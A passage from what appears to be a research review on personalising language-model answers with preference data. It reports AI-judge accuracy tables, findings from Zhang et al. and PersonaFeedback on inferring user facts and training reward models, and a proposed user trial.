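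The researchers then tested whether this information helped an AI judge predict choices it had not seen. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B:

| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographic details | – | 53.9% |
| Inferred description | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected earlier choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Description and earlier choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

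The accuracies are low partly because the benchmark keeps only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. At this model size, the whole improvement came from the user's real choices, and the description did not help, either alone or when added to those choices. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a better prompt for writing descriptions, the description alone raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 59.2%, although the margins of error overlap.

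A developer who uses a judge to label pairs for one person should show it some of that person's actual choices, because each additional choice raised accuracy by about 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena. But a reward model trained on many people's choices, with no information about the individual, reached 71.5% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. In these data, the preferences users shared predicted a person's choices better than a handful of that person's own choices did.

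### Personalised answers that people do not prefer

A correct description of a user does not guarantee a better answer. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested each step from reading a user's past conversations to writing a personalised reply. Their data include 550 conversations from 50 real users, and human annotators checked what the models did at each step.

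In the first step, the model listed lasting facts about the user. The share of facts that annotators doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones, so synthetic conversations make this step look easier than it is. In more than half of the doubtful cases, the model had generalised too far, for example by concluding that someone was learning French because they had asked for one translation. In others, it had mistaken details of the task for facts about the user, such as the work history in a fictional cover letter.

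Next, the models decided which facts should affect the answer to a new prompt. They marked 40 to 60% of the facts as relevant, while each human annotator marked about 20%. The models also agreed with one another more than they did with people, so asking several of them would not have revealed the problem. When Qwen3 4B marked a fact as relevant, it was right 27% of the time before training on the human judgments and 61% of the time afterwards.

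In the last step, five models wrote answers using only the facts that most annotators had considered relevant. Annotators compared each answer with a generic one from the same model. They preferred the personalised answer in 45.4% of cases and rated it equal or worse in the other 54.6%.

AI judges rated the personalised answers higher than people did. Several open-weight judges favoured answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". The human annotators were almost indifferent to these mentions. Among the five models, those that mentioned such facts more often in their own answers also rewarded them more as judges.

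The same habit could enter preference pairs when one model writes the personalised response and a related model labels it. DPO would then train the model to mention the user more often, whether or not the rest of the answer suited them. This is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on pairs labelled this way.

The three annotators were judging answers meant for someone else, so the users might have liked some of the answers that the annotators thought unhelpful. The annotators' ratings also correlated at only about 0.33 with one another. The best AI judge's correlation with the human ratings was about 0.37, so some of the apparent weakness of AI judges reflects disagreement among people.

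### What pairs with and without a persona teach

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about training data in *PersonaFeedback*. They trained reward models, which use the same Bradley–Terry comparison as DPO, on 10,000 synthetic pairs. GPT-4o-mini wrote both responses in each pair, but was given a description of the user only for the chosen one. This is a simple way to make personalised pairs without a judge.

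The researchers tested the reward models on a benchmark of 8,298 human-annotated cases. Nine annotators read a persona and picked the answer that would suit that person best. Most of the personas were fictional, because the researchers had expanded 20 real profiles into 1,700 invented ones. The annotators were therefore also simulating users, though with human judgment.

The easy cases compare a well-personalised answer with one that is generic or does not fit the persona. In the medium and hard cases, the answers differ less in how personalised they are, and the annotators agreed least on the hard ones. The table gives accuracy on questions written for a specific persona. The first figure in each cell is for a model trained on 3,632 general preference pairs, and the second is for a model trained on those plus the 10,000 personalised pairs. Random guessing would score 50%.

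| Reward model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 33.6% → 85.9% | 61.6% → 68.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.6% → 88.7% | 64.3% → 71.2% | 62.7% → 64.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 71.7% → 88.5% | 64.2% → 71.5% | 57.3% → 61.0% |

The gains were 17 to 52 points on the easy cases but only 2 to 4 points on the hard ones. The easy cases contrast a personalised answer with one written without the persona, much as the training pairs do. The models learned to recognise that contrast well but learned much less about which of two personalised answers suits the person better, which is the distinction that matters once a model has a user's description.

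Part of the gain on the easy cases may come from favouring longer answers. Tao and colleagues used another reward model to score the benchmark's answers for verbosity, and found that annotators chose the more verbose answer in 84% of the easy cases and 61% of the hard ones. A reward model could learn this shortcut if the training pairs have the same tendency. The researchers did not control for length in training, so their results can't show whether this happened.

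General preference pairs can also make a model worse at personalisation. After training on them alone, the smallest model picked the personalised answer in 33.6% of the easy cases, well below chance. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 70.1% on these cases before reward training and 59.6% after it. Gemma improved with the same data, so the effect depends on the model.

Without extra training, the best general models were correct on about 70% of the hard cases. The annotators did not always prefer more personal detail. In one example, they rejected a film recommendation that brought in the user's bicycle, game sketches and physics notebook, and chose a plainer answer about the same film series. A dataset that always marks the most personalised response as chosen would teach a model to prefer more personal detail even in cases like this.

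### Asking the users themselves

None of these experiments trains models on both real and synthetic pairs and then has the users say which answers they prefer. The book-review experiment trains on both real and synthetic rejected responses but measures only word overlap. In FSPO's trial, 50 participants gave their preferences, but the model was trained on synthetic pairs and there was no version trained on real ones.

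A trial could fill this gap by collecting real comparisons from each participant and generating synthetic pairs for the same people and prompts. For each participant, one model would train on the real pairs and another on the synthetic ones, starting from the same weights and using the same number of pairs. Participants would then compare their two models' answers to new questions without knowing which model wrote which answer. They should also see answers from a model adapted to a different participant, to check that any improvement is personal.

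Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If people prefer the model trained on real pairs 55% of the time, the trial would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, it would need about twice as many, or roughly 140 people answering 11 questions each, compared with 50 people in FSPO's study.
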